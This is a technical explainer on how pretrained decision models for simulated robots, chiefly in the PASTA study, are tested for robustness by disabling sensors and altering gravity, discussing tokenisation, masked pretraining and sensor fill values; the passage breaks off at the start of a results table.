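# Testing pretrained control models by disabling sensors and changing the physics

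## Pretrained decision models and what it means to test their robustness

A pretrained decision model is a neural network that learns from recordings of movement before it is given a specific task. These recordings, called trajectories, contain a robot's sensor readings and motor actions at each time step. Engineers then use what the network has learned to build a policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. To test the policy's robustness, researchers finish training it and then, without changing it further, switch off a sensor or change the physics of the simulated world in which the robot moves. This work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect reward.

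### The control loop

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, connected by three hinges. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for one standard version of the simulation, lists its sensors and motors. At every time step, the policy receives an observation vector of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles (torso, thigh, leg and foot), two velocities of the torso (forward and vertical), and the four matching angular velocities. The policy returns an action, which consists of three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The simulator then computes how the body moves over the next 0.008 seconds, and the process repeats.

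Each step also yields a reward of 1 point for staying upright, plus the Hopper's forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by more than about 11 degrees. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A Hopper that travels at 2 metres per second for the full eight seconds collects roughly 3,000 points, while one that travels just as fast but falls after 100 steps collects roughly 300. The return therefore depends on time spent upright at least as much as on speed, and a disturbance that tips the body over early removes nearly the whole score.

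The state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, and the observation is what the sensors report of it. If the observation carries all the information in the state, the policy has full observability. If it omits or distorts some of that information, observability is partial, and identical readings may call for different actions at different times. *SMART* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot that navigates by camera. The images are its observations, while its state consists of its true location, its velocity and the positions of the obstacles. Full observability is rare in practice because a robot's sensors may miss things that matter (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For a humanoid robot with 29 joints, *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025)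 uses a simulated state of 463 numbers, but the policy on the real robot receives an observation of only 64.

The Hopper is close to fully observable. Its 11 observed numbers omit its horizontal position, which doesn't affect the next hop on a flat track. They also omit gravity, limb weight and floor friction, but this does no harm as long as those stay constant, because training can build their values into the policy. Switching off a sensor makes the robot partially observed. Changing gravity does too, though less visibly, because no single reading measures it.

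A policy can recover some of the missing information if it has access to past observations. For instance, it can estimate vertical velocity from two successive heights. According to Echchahed and Castro, the two usual ways to supply a history are to feed the policy the last few observations together or to use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step.

### Pretraining on trajectories

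A single network can learn the whole mapping from sensor readings to motor commands, but pretraining splits the job between two. The first network turns recent inputs into a vector of numbers called a representation, and the second, usually much smaller, turns the representation into an action. According to Sun and colleagues, the first stage of training uses a large set of recordings from many tasks, possibly without rewards, while the second uses fewer samples from one task and needs rewards or an expert's demonstrations.

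The first network is often a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which processes a sequence of tokens and weighs each against the others. *PASTA* (Boige, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024), the central study on this subject, turns every number in a trajectory into a token, so one time step of the Hopper becomes 14 tokens (11 readings and 3 torques). It compares two training objectives borrowed from language modelling. In masked prediction, the network learns to fill in a hidden part of the sequence using what comes before and after it. In next-token prediction, the network learns to predict the next number from the past alone. Neither needs rewards or human labels, since the recording itself contains the right answers.

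Learning to fill in hidden readings should plausibly help, because the network can use related readings to do it. It can work out a hidden angular velocity from the joint's angle just before and just after, or a hidden height from the vertical velocity and earlier heights. A network that does this well has encoded how the readings relate to each other and how torques move the body. That looks like relevant practice for coping with a failed sensor. The case for altered gravity is weaker because the network has encoded the regularities of the physics in the recordings.

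Researchers disagree about how complex the pretraining objective needs to be. Sun and colleagues combine three objectives, training a model to predict an encoding of the next observation from the current observation and action, to recover the action that led from one observation to the next, and to recover masked actions from a longer sequence with gaps. They worry that a network trained only on short-term dynamics may give the same representation to two observations that differ in meaning. Boige and colleagues adapted this combination to their own setting and report that plain masking or next-token prediction matched or beat it.

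Researchers can use a pretrained network in three ways. In probing, they freeze it and train only a small policy head on its representation. In fine-tuning, they also train the pretrained weights, either all of them or only those in the last layer. A good score from a probe must come from what the frozen representation contains and what a small head can extract from it, whereas a good score from a fully fine-tuned network may come from the later training.

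Both approaches need some method for training the policy, and the simplest is behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrations. If φ(o) is the representation of an observation o, π the policy head and a the expert's action, training adjusts π (and φ too, in fine-tuning) to make the average of ‖π(φ(o)) − a‖² small. This requires no reward or trial and error, but demonstrations cover only the situations the expert encountered. Sun and colleagues note that an imperfect policy, or uncertainty in the environment, makes the distribution of states in deployment differ from that in the training data. A dead sensor or unfamiliar gravity should have the same effect, but more abruptly.

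The third use is direct prediction, without a policy head. Given a trajectory so far, the pretrained network predicts the next action, the next state, or the action that connects two states. Boige and colleagues score these tasks by prediction error. A low error is evidence of how well the network models the recordings, but nobody has yet used these predictions to keep a robot upright. The sensor and gravity tests use trained policies instead.

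### Behaviour foundation models

A behaviour foundation model learns from transitions without rewards and, given a reward function, returns a policy for it without further training. One prominent design is the forward-backward representation, which *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) describes and extends. A forward model F takes a state s, an action a and a task vector z, and returns a vector that summarises where the robot will go if it takes that action and pursues that task from then on. A backward model B takes a state and returns a vector that summarises the routes leading to it. Training pushes the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) towards a measure of how much time the robot will spend at a later state s′, with visits further in the future counting for less, relative to how common s′ is in the data. To specify a task, the user labels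 some recorded states with rewards, typically no more than 10,000, and sets z to the average of R(s)B(s) over them, where R(s) is the reward for state s. Expected return is the time spent in each state multiplied by its reward, summed over states, so F(s, a, z)·z estimates the return that follows from action a, and the policy picks the action with the largest estimate. If the labels reward a Hopper for having its torso high, z points more towards the backward vectors of high-torso states. Li and colleagues have run a model of this kind on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1.

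### Robustness, generalisation and adaptation

Adapting to a new reward is different from adapting to new physics. Jeen (2024), in the doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a smart thermostat trained to hold a building at 22°C. If it must now hold the building at 18°C, it has to generalise to a new task. If it must hold 22°C in a different building, where heat moves differently, it has to generalise to new dynamics. Behaviour foundation models are built to generalise to new tasks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as one that returns policies for many reward functions "for a fixed MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment, including its physics, so this definition does not cover a change in gravity.

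Jeen and colleagues distinguish generalisation from robustness when the physics changes. Let θ be the physical parameters and J(π, θ) the return of policy π under them. Generalisation is the average of J(π, θ) over a set of test parameters that is separate from the training set. Robustness is the minimum of J(π, θ) over a single set used for both training and testing. The two measures can differ widely. For example, if a hypothetical policy scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at three strengths of gravity, its average would be 0.6 and its minimum 0.1.

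Researchers disagree about whether the average or the minimum matters more. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticizes worst-case analysis as too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and proposes an expectation over the possible dynamics instead. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a policy learned in an ideal environment might fail catastrophically after a small change, and counts robotics among the high-stakes uses. An average can hide such a failure. The minimum seems the better guide if one fall would wreck the machine, but the average is probably fine for comparing learning methods in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

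The literature does not keep to these definitions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) comes close to the strict sense of robustness in its final evaluation, which freezes the trained policy and then trains an adversary to find the perturbations that most harm the policy's performance. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) trains only in the unaltered environment and reports "robustness" as average return at each level of perturbation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) goes further and equates evaluating robustness with measuring how well agents generalise to unfamiliar variations of an environment. The tests on pretrained models follow this looser usage. In the terms of Jeen and colleagues, changing gravity after training tests generalisation from a training set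 that contains only one version of the physics.

Adaptation differs in that it requires behaviour to change in response to the new conditions. Li and colleagues distinguish zero-shot use, in which the policy is deployed without further practice, from few-shot adaptation, in which it gathers new experience over a few episodes. They use that experience to search for a better task vector and leave the network's weights unchanged. Jeen also describes policies that adjust within a single episode by inferring the altered dynamics from their recent history. Boige and colleagues write of "adapting to dynamics change", although they do not update their policies after training. This counts as adaptation only if the transformer infers the change from its recent inputs, and the return alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

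### The two tests and the reasons for them

In the sensor test, researchers train a policy on complete observations and then run it with one reading replaced by a fixed value. The body and the physics stay the same, but the policy has worse information about them. In the dynamics test, every reading is accurate but the physics changes, so the same torque moves the body by a different amount. A push that used to produce a hop may produce a stumble or a leap. The policy gets no further training in either test. Boige and colleagues ran both tests on the Hopper and three other simulated robots, setting readings to zero one at a time and multiplying gravity by four different factors.

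Robustness matters to robot builders because malfunctioning sensors and varying environments can put a robot's decisions at risk, as Boige and colleagues note. Jeen adds that a machine has only finitely many sensors, and that the physics may change between data collection and deployment. Simulators are never exact either, and even small mismatches with reality can make conventional methods fail. Unlearning the habits of the training environment can take millions of further interactions, and a robot whose joint sensor fails in mid-stride has no time for them. The perturbations in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* include friction, body mass and joint damping, which a wet floor, a heavy load or a worn joint would change. A robot on Earth is much more likely to meet these changes than a change in gravity, which researchers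 make mainly because it is easy to do in a simulator.

Teams that intend to deploy a robot usually prepare it for such changes during training. Li and colleagues vary the limb masses, friction, joint offsets and the torso's centre of mass, and they add sensor noise and physical disturbances. This preparation may reduce performance. In simulation, an idealised version of their model, with the full state and unvaried physics, earned an average return of 299.3 on reward tasks, against 221.9 for the deployable version under varied physics. The two versions differ in both sensing and physics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Tests of pretraining, by contrast, keep the alterations out of the training phase. If a policy had already practised with broken sensors, a good score could come from that practice and would be weak evidence about the pretrained representation.

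## How the PASTA study runs the two tests

In the PASTA study, Boige and colleagues record skilled robots, pretrain a transformer on the recordings, train a policy on top of it, and only then disable sensors or change gravity.

### Recordings of four robots

The robots run in Brax, a simulator whose environments closely match those of the older MuJoCo. Besides the Hopper, the study uses HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six motor torques; Walker2d, a two-legged relative of the Hopper, also with six; and Ant, a torso on four jointed legs, with eight. It uses Atari games only for imitation learning, so neither test involves them.

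For each robot, Boige and colleagues trained 10 agents with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. They kept the last 20% of each agent's trajectories, when it should have been at its most skilled, which gave 40 million time steps in total. Each trajectory is 1,000 steps long. If a full episode lasts 1,000 steps and a fall ends it early, as in the standard Hopper, the recordings contain no falls and probably few stumbles. This matters because both tests are likely to cause stumbles and falls. Sun and colleagues pretrained SMART on much worse data, from either the early exploratory phase of training or random movements, and it still beat training from scratch. Boige and colleagues leave such data to future work.

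The PASTA study puts the whole dataset at 680 million tokens, or 17 per time step, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its description. Hopper needs 14 tokens per step and HalfCheetah 24. Even if Walker2d and Ant each had only the 11 sensors that the failure test covers, they would need 17 and 19, and the total would be 740 million. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the results, but anyone rebuilding the dataset would run into it.

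One version of the model trains on data from all four robots together, with an extra token at the start of each sequence to identify the robot. Other versions train on data from a single robot each. Every version trains on the same number of tokens to keep the comparison fair.

### From readings to tokens

Most earlier models of this kind use one token for a whole state and another for a whole action. Wu, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), for example, use a learned encoder to turn each state into a single vector in *Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control*. Boige and colleagues call this approach modality-level tokenisation and compare it with component-level tokenisation, which gives every sensor reading and every torque its own token.

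To make a component-level token, the encoder first compresses the reading into the range from −1 to 1 with mu-law encoding. The standard form maps x to sign(x)·ln(1 + μ|x|)/ln(1 + μ), where a larger constant μ spreads small values further apart. The encoder then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.002 wide, and uses the bin number as the token. Because small values are spread apart before binning, readings near zero get finer resolution than large ones. The transformer also receives a learned code for each reading's place in the observation vector (0 to 10 for the Hopper), so it can tell a height from an angle, and a second code for relative position in the sequence.

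The choice of token matters for the sensor test. When one of the Hopper's sensors fails, a component-level model gets one wrong token per time step and ten correct ones for the other readings. A modality-level model gets a single token that combines the bad reading with the other ten. The component-level model should therefore be able to discount the bad reading more easily, provided it can identify it.

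The drawback is a shorter memory, because the transformer's window of 128 tokens covers only about 9 time steps of the Hopper (128/14) and about 5 of HalfCheetah (128/24), counting the current one. At the standard Hopper's 0.008 seconds per step, 9 steps last about 0.07 seconds. Sun and colleagues gave SMART a window of 30 steps and report that 5, 10 or 20 did not work as well when they trained from scratch. However, their model had to extract velocities from camera images, whereas the PASTA robots measure many of theirs directly. A short window may still be long enough for the gravity test, because while the Hopper is in the air, the change in its vertical velocity from one step to the next reveals the strength of gravity.

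Boige and colleagues don't specify whether the modality-level models also have a window of 128 tokens. If they do, the window covers 64 steps at two tokens per step, and comparing the two kinds of token also means comparing long and short histories.

The paper presents component-level tokens as more efficient. In its example, a state has two components with nine possible values each, which requires 2 × 9 = 18 inputs at component level and 9 × 9 = 81 at state level. This advantage holds only if a model assigns a separate symbol to every possible state. Wu and colleagues' learned encoder doesn't do that, and it produces much shorter sequences.

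### Four pretraining objectives

Boige and colleagues compare four component-level objectives, marked by the prefix "C-". C-GPT is plain next-token prediction. C-BERT is masked prediction with the usual settings of the language model BERT. It picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, leaves the other 10% unchanged, and trains the network to recover the originals. In a full window, it picks about 19 tokens, of which 15 become masks and two become random tokens.

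The random replacements are the closest thing in C-BERT to a sensor that returns a wrong but plausible number. Masking is less like a sensor failure, because a dead sensor's reading is missing at every step, while C-BERT hides each token with a probability of 0.12 (0.15 × 0.8). If it picks tokens independently, the chance that it masks a given Hopper reading in all nine steps of the window is 0.12⁹, or about 5 in a billion. When a reading is masked, the network can therefore almost always see that sensor's reading a few steps earlier or later, which is never possible in the sensor test.

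C-MTM adapts the objective of Wu and colleagues, who mask tokens at random but require at least one masked token to have no visible tokens after it. A robot in operation has no access to future readings, and a network always trained with both past and future visible might come to depend on the future. In their experiments, this rule often beat purely random masking when the network had to choose actions. Boige and colleagues adapt the rule by masking random components plus a share of the final tokens, up to one full time step. Wu and colleagues also vary the proportion of masked tokens between 0 and 60%. If C-MTM keeps that range, then at 60% masking it hides a given Hopper reading throughout the window about 1% of the time (0.6⁹). C-MTM would then train with a missing sensor far more often than C-BERT does, yet C-BERT had the higher average across the study's tasks, which include both robustness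 tests.

The original Masked Trajectory Model can also control a robot directly, without a policy head, which PASTA doesn't attempt. Wu and colleagues hide the next action, have the network predict it, and execute the prediction. After training on expert recordings of the Hopper, this method scored 107 on a scale where an expert scores 100, against 111 for a plain network trained only to imitate. On mixed-quality recordings it scored 29, against 36 for both the plain network and a masked model specialised for imitation, so the more flexible model performed worse. *M³PC* (2024) combines this type of model's predictions of rewards, returns and next states to plan ahead while the robot is running.

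Wu and colleagues also treat missing data as masked data. In one experiment, 1% of the training recordings were complete and 95% lacked the actions, and adding the incomplete recordings improved performance. The same method could mark a dead sensor's data as missing, but the PASTA test doesn't use it.

C-SMART comes from Sun and colleagues, whose three prediction tasks contribute equally to the training loss. When the network has to recover the action between two observations, they hide that action so that the network can't copy it. For the longer sequences with gaps, they make the task harder during training by increasing the number of masked actions from 1 to the full window length L, and the number of masked observations from 1 to L/2. They stop at half because a robot can usually get from one observation to a distant one by several routes, so the right actions become ambiguous if too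 few observations in between are visible. Removing either the long-range task or the two short-range ones lowered their scores considerably. C-SMART masks a random fraction of the components within an observation or action, whereas SMART masks all of it.

Boige and colleagues wrote their own implementations of SMART and the Masked Trajectory Model (MTM). SMART was built for camera images, and the original MTM takes the return as an input, which PASTA leaves out. A low score for C-SMART or C-MTM is therefore much stronger evidence about those masking patterns in PASTA's setting than about the original systems.

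### Training the policy

For the two tests, Boige and colleagues train policies by behavioural cloning on data held out from pretraining. The transformer takes the recent window as input, and its output at the last observed token, a vector of 256 numbers, is the representation. A policy head with one hidden layer of 512 units maps this vector to torques. Training runs for 80,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, still with all sensors working and normal gravity.

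The baseline is a plain feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron, that learns from raw observations without pretraining. It has at least three layers of 256 units. Boige and colleagues say the two kinds of policy have a comparable number of parameters, but this appears to hold only for the policy head. For the Hopper, three hidden layers of 256 units have about 135,000 parameters and the policy head has about 133,000, but the transformer underneath adds nearly 7 million. They report that larger plain networks performed no better.

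The plain network also seems to receive only the current observation, since the description mentions no history. If so, it cannot estimate a missing velocity from two successive positions, whereas the transformer can. The comparison favours the plain network in one respect, because Boige and colleagues tuned it separately for every robot and every task, while all the pretrained models share one set of settings. Taken literally, this means they chose the baseline's settings for the sensor test by its scores with broken sensors. They also run the transformer from random weights, without pretraining. This untrained-backbone control has the same size and window as the pretrained model.

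### Disabling sensors and changing gravity

For the sensor test, Boige and colleagues set 11 readings on each robot to zero, one at a time. Each zero goes through the tokeniser like any other value, so the transformer receives a reading of zero rather than the mask symbol used in pretraining.

The 11 sensors in the failure test are everything the Hopper observes, but the other robots have more. HalfCheetah has 18 readings, so 7 of them never fail. On Ant, the sensors that fail include the torso's height, its orientation and six joint angles, but neither joint of the back right leg and no velocities. For Walker2d and Ant, the list matches the first 11 entries of the standard observation vector. It looks as if the number 11 came from the Hopper and was reused for the other robots.

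The test therefore differs between robots. Six of the Hopper's 11 failures remove a velocity, compared with three for HalfCheetah, three for Walker2d and none for Ant. A model with a memory may be able to fill in a missing velocity, which would give it an advantage on the Hopper that it lacks on Ant. The sensor score averages over these failures, so a policy could score well while depending completely on a sensor that the test never disables.

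The gravity test uses a wrapper from the software library QDax to multiply gravity by a constant, which is 1 during training and 0.1, 0.25, 4 or 10 during evaluation. The multiplier stays the same for the whole episode. If normal gravity is 9.8 m/s², the four evaluation settings are roughly 1, 2.5, 39 and 98 m/s².

Boige and colleagues train each method with five random seeds and evaluate it over 256 rollouts, or complete episodes. If the 256 apply to each seed and each alteration, one method on one robot is tested in 14,080 episodes with a broken sensor and 5,120 with altered gravity. That is plenty to average out random variation within episodes. Random variation in training is harder to average out with only five seeds, and it isn't clear whether each seed includes a new round of pretraining or only a new policy on the same pretrained network.

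### Whether the representation was frozen

The largest gap in the description is what happens to the transformer's weights during policy training. Boige and colleagues describe probing, fine-tuning of the last layer and full fine-tuning, but they don't label their robustness scores with any of the three. They write that they "systematically fine-tune all models for all downstream tasks and domains", and they list the two robustness tests among the "fine-tuning downstream tasks" in a figure caption. Fine-tuning therefore seems more likely than probing, but it is unclear whether they trained the whole transformer or only its last layer.

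The study's other results also make it unlikely that the robustness scores come from probes. Probing did worse than the plain network across the study as a whole, but the pretrained models in the robustness table beat the plain network. Boige and colleagues attribute probing's weaker results mainly to a possible mismatch between the pretraining tasks and the later ones. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that freezing SMART's pretrained weights worked in relatively simple environments but failed in harder ones, so they fine-tuned the entire model everywhere.

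If Boige and colleagues did the same, later training changed the pretrained representation before the two tests. The scores would then show whether pretrained weights are a good starting point for learning a robust policy, not whether the pretrained representation itself carries information that survives a sensor failure. The later training could have changed the representation a great deal, since the policy is trained for 80,000 updates. Pretraining makes three passes over the data in batches of 4,096. If a batch consists of that many windows, this comes to between 3,900 and 29,300 updates, depending on how much the windows overlap.

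Repeating the experiment with frozen weights should take modest compute, and Boige and colleagues kept their models below 7 million parameters partly so that others could reproduce the work. Their paper doesn't link to its code, though Wu and colleagues' paper does. Brax and QDax are publicly available, so another team could reconstruct the simulator and the gravity changes fairly closely. The team would have to write its own pretraining code from the paper's description and choose the mu-law constant, the size of the held-out dataset and how much of the transformer to fine-tune.

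## What happens when a sensor is disabled

Suppose the Hopper is running with its torso 1.2 metres above the ground when its height sensor fails. In Boige and colleagues' test, the height reading becomes zero and stays there, while the torso keeps moving as before. The effect on the torques depends on the network that receives the zero.

In a plain network, each unit of the first layer multiplies every reading by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a unit gives height the weight w, replacing a height reading of 1.2 with zero changes its sum by −1.2w. With the same weight, losing a joint angle of 0.1 radians would change the sum by only −0.1w. The height failure shifts the sum in every unit that uses height, so the later layers receive values based on sums that probably never arose in training.

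The transformer first turns the zero into a token. Mu-law encoding maps zero to zero, so the token is the one for the middle of the range. That token is common in training because angles and velocities often pass through zero, but it has probably never appeared with the position code for height. The network could still discount the wrong reading, but the policy's training never rewarded doing so because all the sensors worked.

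In both cases, a wrong torque puts the body in a slightly unusual posture, and the policy has to respond to that posture with the same sensor missing. Small errors can build up this way into a fall.

### Why zero is mild for some sensors and severe for others

A standard Hopper episode ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres, so a running Hopper's height is never zero. But a joint angle of zero only means that the joint is in its reference position, and vertical velocity is zero at the top of every hop. Ant's orientation consists of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. While the body is upright and facing straight ahead, three of them are near 0 and the fourth is near 1. Zeroing one of the three changes almost nothing, but zeroing the fourth leaves a set of numbers that doesn't describe any orientation.

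Replacing a sensor reading that has average m and variance V with a constant c gives an average squared error of V + (m − c)². For example, if the Hopper's height averages 1.2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is 0.01 when the fill value is the average and 1.45 when it is zero. The choice between the average and zero hardly matters for most of the velocities. In a steady gait, each joint returns to the same angle and the torso to the same height every cycle, so the vertical velocity and the four angular velocities all average about zero.

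The same rule produces 11 disturbances of very different sizes. Even the mild ones are mild only at a given moment, because a joint angle that stays at zero for a whole episode contradicts the angular velocity sensor, which shows the joint swinging back and forth.

### Fill values and what they simulate

Setting a disabled sensor's reading to zero is a reasonable way to simulate a cut wire, or software that defaults to zero when it gets no data. Setting it to the sensor's average simulates a system that has detected the fault and inserted a neutral value. Many papers rescale each sensor's readings to have an average of zero, so "zeroing" a sensor in those papers means replacing its reading with the average.

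Repeating the last reading simulates a lost network packet or a frozen sensor. This is nearly harmless at first. If the torso is rising at 1 metre per second, the held height is wrong by 8 millimetres after one step and by 8 centimetres after ten. In general, the average squared error after k steps is 2V(1 − ρ), where V is the variance of the reading and ρ is the correlation between readings k steps apart. The error starts near zero and can reach 4V when the gait is half a cycle out of phase with the held value.

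A mask token simulates a failure that something else has already detected, so it tests whether the network can do without the reading, but not whether it can notice that the reading is wrong. Substituting readings from another episode tests the latter, because each value is plausible and changes realistically over time, and only disagreement with the other sensors reveals the error. The average squared error is 2V, twice the error from substituting the sensor's average. This method would complement zeros well in the Hopper test, where setting height to zero is an extreme failure simply because real heights are far from zero.

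The closest thing to a direct comparison of fill values comes from outside robotics. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) study models that estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as the temperature of a tyre, from other sensors. They corrupt one sensor at a time on nine datasets and divide the resulting error by the error with all sensors working. For an ordinary transformer, replacing a sensor's reading with its average multiplied the error by 1.72, while a reading stuck at 0.15 to 3 standard deviations above the average multiplied it by 2.53. The average increased the error less than the stuck reading did for all nine models tested. The average is probably the less harmful fill value in control too, but the ratios can't be carried over, because these models only predict and their mistakes don't affect the next reading as a robot's do.

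### Permanent loss, intermittent loss, noise and stuck sensors

When a sensor is lost for good, its past readings soon stop being useful, and the policy has to get the information from other sensors. If the sensor only drops out now and then, its recent readings are still useful. If it is noisy, averaging n readings reduces the noise by a factor of √n, as long as the true value changes little over those readings. A stuck sensor gives a constant value that may look normal. For a policy that gets no fault signal, a sensor stuck at zero is identical to a missing sensor filled with zero, so the test by Boige and colleagues covers both.

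Brandt and colleagues test ten kinds of fault, including bias (a constant offset), drift, outliers and clipping. Stuck sensors did the most damage, multiplying the models' error by 1.92 on average, while mild clipping raised it by only 7%. Bias and noise were given the same typical size, but bias multiplied the error by 1.81 and noise by 1.55. The models may average out some of the noise, which they can't do with a constant offset. Two of the models trained with faults were exceptions and did worse with noise than with bias.

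In an earlier reinforcement learning study, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) tested intermittent sensor loss. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for short, readable programs that imitated it. They then blocked the sensors for engine speed and position across the track, which they knew the programs relied on. When each reading had a 50% chance of being null, the network crashed after 21 metres on one track and 71 on another, while the programs covered 1,976 and 1,477 metres. With a 90% chance, the network covered 17 and 20 metres and the programs 200 and 287.

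The simple programs drove more slowly and steered much more smoothly than the network. With working sensors, they took 62 seconds per lap on the easier track, against 54 for the network, and 159 against 110 on the harder one. A slower, smoother car has more time to recover from a bad reading, whatever controls it, so the programs' robustness may not come from their simplicity.

The fill value for a lost reading can greatly change the acceleration program's command. The program computes the command by adding three terms: 3.97 times the gap between the target engine speed (0.44 in the simulator's units) and the latest reading, 0.01 times the sum of the last five gaps, and 48.79 times the previous reading minus the latest one. At a steady 0.44, all three are zero. If one reading is lost and arrives as a zero, the command jumps to about 1.7 + 0.004 + 21.5 = 23.2. When the sensor recovers a step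 later, the last term changes sign and the command drops to about −21.5. The simulator clips such values, so the car would get one step of full throttle and then one step at the other extreme. If the software repeated the last reading instead, the command would stay at zero.

### How a policy can compensate

Losing a sensor doesn't affect a policy that never used it. The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues found has 29 sensors available and uses two, so the other 27 could fail without changing the acceleration. Such robustness can also be a sign of a poor model. On a chemical plant dataset with 33 sensors, six of the nine models that Brandt and colleagues tested lost no more than 1% of their accuracy. But even with every sensor working, the ordinary transformer's error was about 80% of the error from always guessing the average, so it had little accuracy to lose. On a battery dataset,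 where the models' errors were only 4% to 14% of that baseline, every model's error at least doubled.

Other sensors may provide the same information as the disabled one. While the Hopper's foot is on the ground, the height of its torso is roughly the sum of each segment's length times the cosine of its tilt, and the angle sensors provide the tilts. This does not work once the Hopper leaves the ground, because the same posture can occur at any height. In the air, a policy with a memory could instead start from the height at take-off and add the vertical velocity times 0.008 seconds at every step.

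Past observations can also replace a missing velocity reading. Suppose the vertical velocity sensor reads zero, and the last two heights are 1.200 and 1.212 metres. The torso has risen 0.012 metres in 0.008 seconds, so its average velocity was 1.5 metres per second. If the Hopper is in the air, gravity has slowed it by about 0.04 metres per second since the midpoint of that interval, so its current velocity is about 1.46 metres per second.

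The estimate is sensitive to errors in the heights. If each height has a random error of 1 millimetre, the velocity has an error of √2 × 0.001/0.008, or about 0.18 metres per second. Comparing heights eight steps apart reduces the error to about 0.02 metres per second, but gives the velocity at the middle of the interval, 0.032 seconds ago. In the air, the torso's upward velocity has since fallen by 0.31 metres per second. The network can correct for this if it has learned how strong gravity is, though the correction is harder when the foot is pushing against the ground.

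Converting readings to tokens adds rounding errors. Boige and colleagues use 1,024 bins, which mu-law encoding makes wider for large readings. If the constant μ were 100, a bin near a reading of 1 would be about 9 millimetres wide. A torso rising at 1 metre per second moves 8 millimetres per step, so two successive heights could easily fall in the same bin, making the torso appear still. Over the full nine-step window, the torso would cross about seven bins, enough for a rough estimate of its speed. Angles near zero have much finer bins, so angular velocities should be easier to recover.

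Unlike the other five velocities, forward velocity can't be calculated from changes in position, because the Hopper has no sensor for its horizontal position. A policy could instead work it out from the joint movements while the foot is on the ground, provided the foot doesn't slip, and then assume it stays the same in the air. This takes both redundancy and history, so losing the forward velocity may be harder to make up for than losing any of the others.

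A policy could do all of this, but behavioural cloning with working sensors gives it little reason to learn how, since it can copy the expert from the direct readings. If two sensors carry the same information, training may make the policy rely on either one or on a mixture of both, and the backup helps only if the policy happens to use it in the right way. A policy is more likely to learn such skills from masked pretraining.

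### How closely masked pretraining resembles sensor loss

C-BERT, the masked model that Boige and colleagues chose for most of their analysis, replaces 80% of the tokens it has to recover with a mask token, which marks exactly which readings are missing. The sensor test instead feeds the network a zero that isn't marked as missing, so the network has to detect the failure before it can estimate the missing reading.

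C-BERT's random tokens give the network some practice at handling wrong readings. They replace 10% of the selected tokens, and another 10% are left unchanged, so a selected token that is still visible has a 50% chance of being wrong. A network that copied visible tokens would do badly on these, so pretraining rewards it for checking each reading against the others. This is probably C-BERT's most useful feature for the sensor test, even though random tokens make up only 1.5% of all tokens.

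Pretraining with random tokens doesn't cover the way a dead sensor fails. A random token usually stands out because it doesn't fit the correct readings from the same sensor one step earlier and one step later. A dead height sensor reads zero at all nine steps in the window, so every reading matches its neighbours. The network can detect the failure only from the other sensors, or from never having seen a height of zero. If it has learned to check each reading mainly against the ones just before and after it, the zeros will pass that check.

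Running the test twice on the same policy, once with zeros and once with mask tokens, would help show why it fails. A policy that did well with the mask but badly with zeros could evidently manage without the reading but did not detect that the sensor had failed. A policy that did badly with both may never have learned to compensate for the missing reading, or may have lost that ability during later training, when no masks appeared. Boige and colleagues report only the version with zeros, in which their pretrained model scored 0.69 of an expert's return and the same transformer without pretraining scored 0.55.

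### Training with missing readings

Other researchers have taken a more direct approach by removing readings during training. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from past observations, past actions and the reward still to be collected. The researchers randomly drop whole observations from the recordings, along with the reward signal, and fill each gap by repeating the last one that arrived. They also give the network a learned code for the number of steps since that observation. In a short final phase, they freeze most of the network and train only this code and the action output, usually at a higher drop rate.

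The resulting policy performed almost as well on the two-legged Walker2d when 80% of the observations were missing. An ordinary Decision Transformer trained on the same recordings scored close to zero once the drop rate passed 67%. At that rate, the latest observation is on average only about two steps old (0.67/0.33), but gaps of ten steps or more should occur about six times in an episode of 1,000 steps, and one such gap can be enough to cause a fall.

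The ordinary Decision Transformer also received past observations and actions, so having a history is evidently not enough. The policy also needs training in how to use that history when the current observation is missing. This is a reason for caution about PASTA, whose transformer has a history but learns its policy from complete observations. However, dropping most of the observations is a much harsher disturbance than losing one sensor in 11. Hu and colleagues also give the policy the age of its information, which the test with zeros does not provide.

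Jeen and colleagues study the same problem in behaviour foundation models. In their "flickering" condition, they set the whole observation to zero with a probability of 0.2 at each step. In their "noisy" condition, they add random noise to every reading. They test three simulated robots on four tasks each, such as standing, walking and running. The baseline is a forward-backward model without memory. One alternative receives the last four observations and actions together, and another has a recurrent memory trained on sequences of 32 steps. The oracle policy is a forward-backward model trained and tested on the full state. The table gives the overall scores from their appendix.

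| Robot and condition | No memory | Last four steps | Recurrent memory | Oracle policy |
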